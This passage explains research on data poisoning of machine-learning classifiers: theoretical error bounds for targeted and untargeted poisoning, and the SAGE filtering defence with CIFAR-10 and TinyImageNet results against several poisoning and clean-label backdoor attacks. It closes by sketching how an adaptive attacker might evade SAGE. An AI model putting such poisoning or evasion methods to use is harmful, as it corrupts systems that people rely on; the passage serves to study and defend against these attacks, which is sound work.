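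Their learner also splits the data, trains a model on each part and takes a vote. With 10,000 examples, of which the attacker can replace 10 (η = 0.1%), it makes 70 parts of about 143 examples. A good learner's error with that many examples is at most about d/143, or 2.1% for straight lines. The attacker can change at most 10 of the 70 votes, so about 25 models must already be wrong about the target for the attack to succeed. If the average error is 2.1%, that many models can be wrong on at most 5.9% of inputs (2.1% × 70/25). Doubling η halves the size of the parts, which roughly doubles the error.

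Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on dη by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A small example shows why, and how an untargeted attacker differs. Suppose there are 101 kinds of input and the learner must learn the label of each, so d is 101. One kind makes up 90% of the data, and each of the other 100 makes up 0.1%. In 10,000 training examples, each rare kind occurs about ten times.

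An attacker who knows the target and can change ten training examples relabels half the examples of the target's kind, so the learner has to guess the target's label. The attacker can do this for any rare kind, which makes 10% of inputs vulnerable, and guessing on those inputs gives an overall error of about 5%. An attacker who doesn't know the target has to choose in advance which kinds to spoil, and ten changes are enough for about two kinds, or 0.2% of inputs.

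In general, a learner can limit the error an untargeted attacker can cause to about 2η, whatever the value of d, by choosing the model with the fewest training errors. The perfect model disagrees with at most a share η of the poisoned data, so the chosen model does too. It therefore makes mistakes on at most 2η of the clean data, and with enough data its error on new inputs will be similar. Finding that model can take an impractical amount of computation. When the attacker knows the target, the factor of 2 becomes a factor proportional to d. For deep networks, d is usually so large that the dη bound guarantees nothing.

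Targeted attacks do even more harm when no model in the class is perfect. For example, a learner might have to predict the next toss of a possibly biased coin from earlier tosses, using a fixed rule such as predicting heads when more than half of them were heads. If the coin is close to fair, an attacker who knows the next toss can change a few earlier ones to push the count to the wrong side of the threshold. The learner will then be wrong almost every time, while random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

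The learner can avoid this by using randomness, letting the probability of predicting heads rise gradually as the share of heads goes from slightly below half to slightly above. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the best achievable excess error, meaning error above that of the best model in the class, is then about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For one coin, the learner should spread this rise over a range of roughly √η. Changing a share η of the tosses then changes the prediction probability by about η/√η = √η, or about 10% when η is 1%, ignoring constants. By the same argument as before, an untargeted attacker can cause an excess error of only about 2%. A suitably designed learner keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

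### SAGE: finding poison from a few known examples

A defender can also try to remove the poison before training, though this gives no guarantee. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, does this with a small set of training examples that an expert has identified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 the set has 22 images, with two clean images from each class and two poisoned images. Many earlier defences use a larger reference set and assume that all of it is clean, but they can fail if even 1% of it is poisoned.

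Twenty-two images are far too few to train a detector, so SAGE trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. In each training step, the extractor has to predict the classes of some images from their similarity to others, which teaches it to place similar images close together. The defender then gives each unverified training image i the score

score(i) = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

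summing over the verified images j. Here gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean images, sim is the cosine of the angle between two images' features, and τ controls how much the closest images dominate. The score is a weighted share of poison among the verified images, and the defender removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 scores only 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE removes it only if it is clearly closer to the known poison.

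The same procedure applies to both kinds of attack. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images. The first three attacks target one image and change each pixel by at most 16 steps. The others are clean-label backdoors. Narcissus optimises the trigger, while the three Wicked Oddities attacks select which images to poison.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with SAGE |
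|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90% | 27% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 94% | 46% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 94% | 34% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

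In the single-image tests, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poison images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. EPIC, another defence, also reduced the success rate of gradient matching to 5%, but it removed about 20,000 images, 40% of the training set. Against the Wicked Oddities attacks, the defence FLARE reduced attack success rates further than SAGE did, but it left the model only 46% to 55% accurate on clean data.

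Removing poison probably doesn't explain the whole drop in success for the single-image attacks. A defence called Meta-Sift found only 24 of the 500 gradient-matching images at a limit of 8 steps, yet success fell from 75% to 20%. Clean accuracy also fell by nearly six points, although Meta-Sift removed just 2% of the data. The networks trained after filtering may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way, so the number of poison images found is better evidence for SAGE than the success rate. For the backdoors, the paper reports only success rates, which remain considerable, perhaps because a trigger can work with the few dozen poison images that a good filter might miss.

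On TinyImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poison images, and the success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 30% to 10%.

SAGE's need for verified poison is a serious practical limit. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, an expert who never makes mistakes has to inspect about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poison that changes images but not labels. At that rate, finding two would take about 1,400 inspections, or about 14,000 if the attacker used 50 poison images instead of 500. SAGE also needs clean examples that cover the classes evenly. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random, SAGE needed about five verified poison images to find most of the rest, and it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

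Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who tries to evade it. Such an attacker could make the poison images less similar to each other, so that the two the expert finds reveal little about the others. Han and colleagues expect this to make each poison image less effective, but how much less is unknown.
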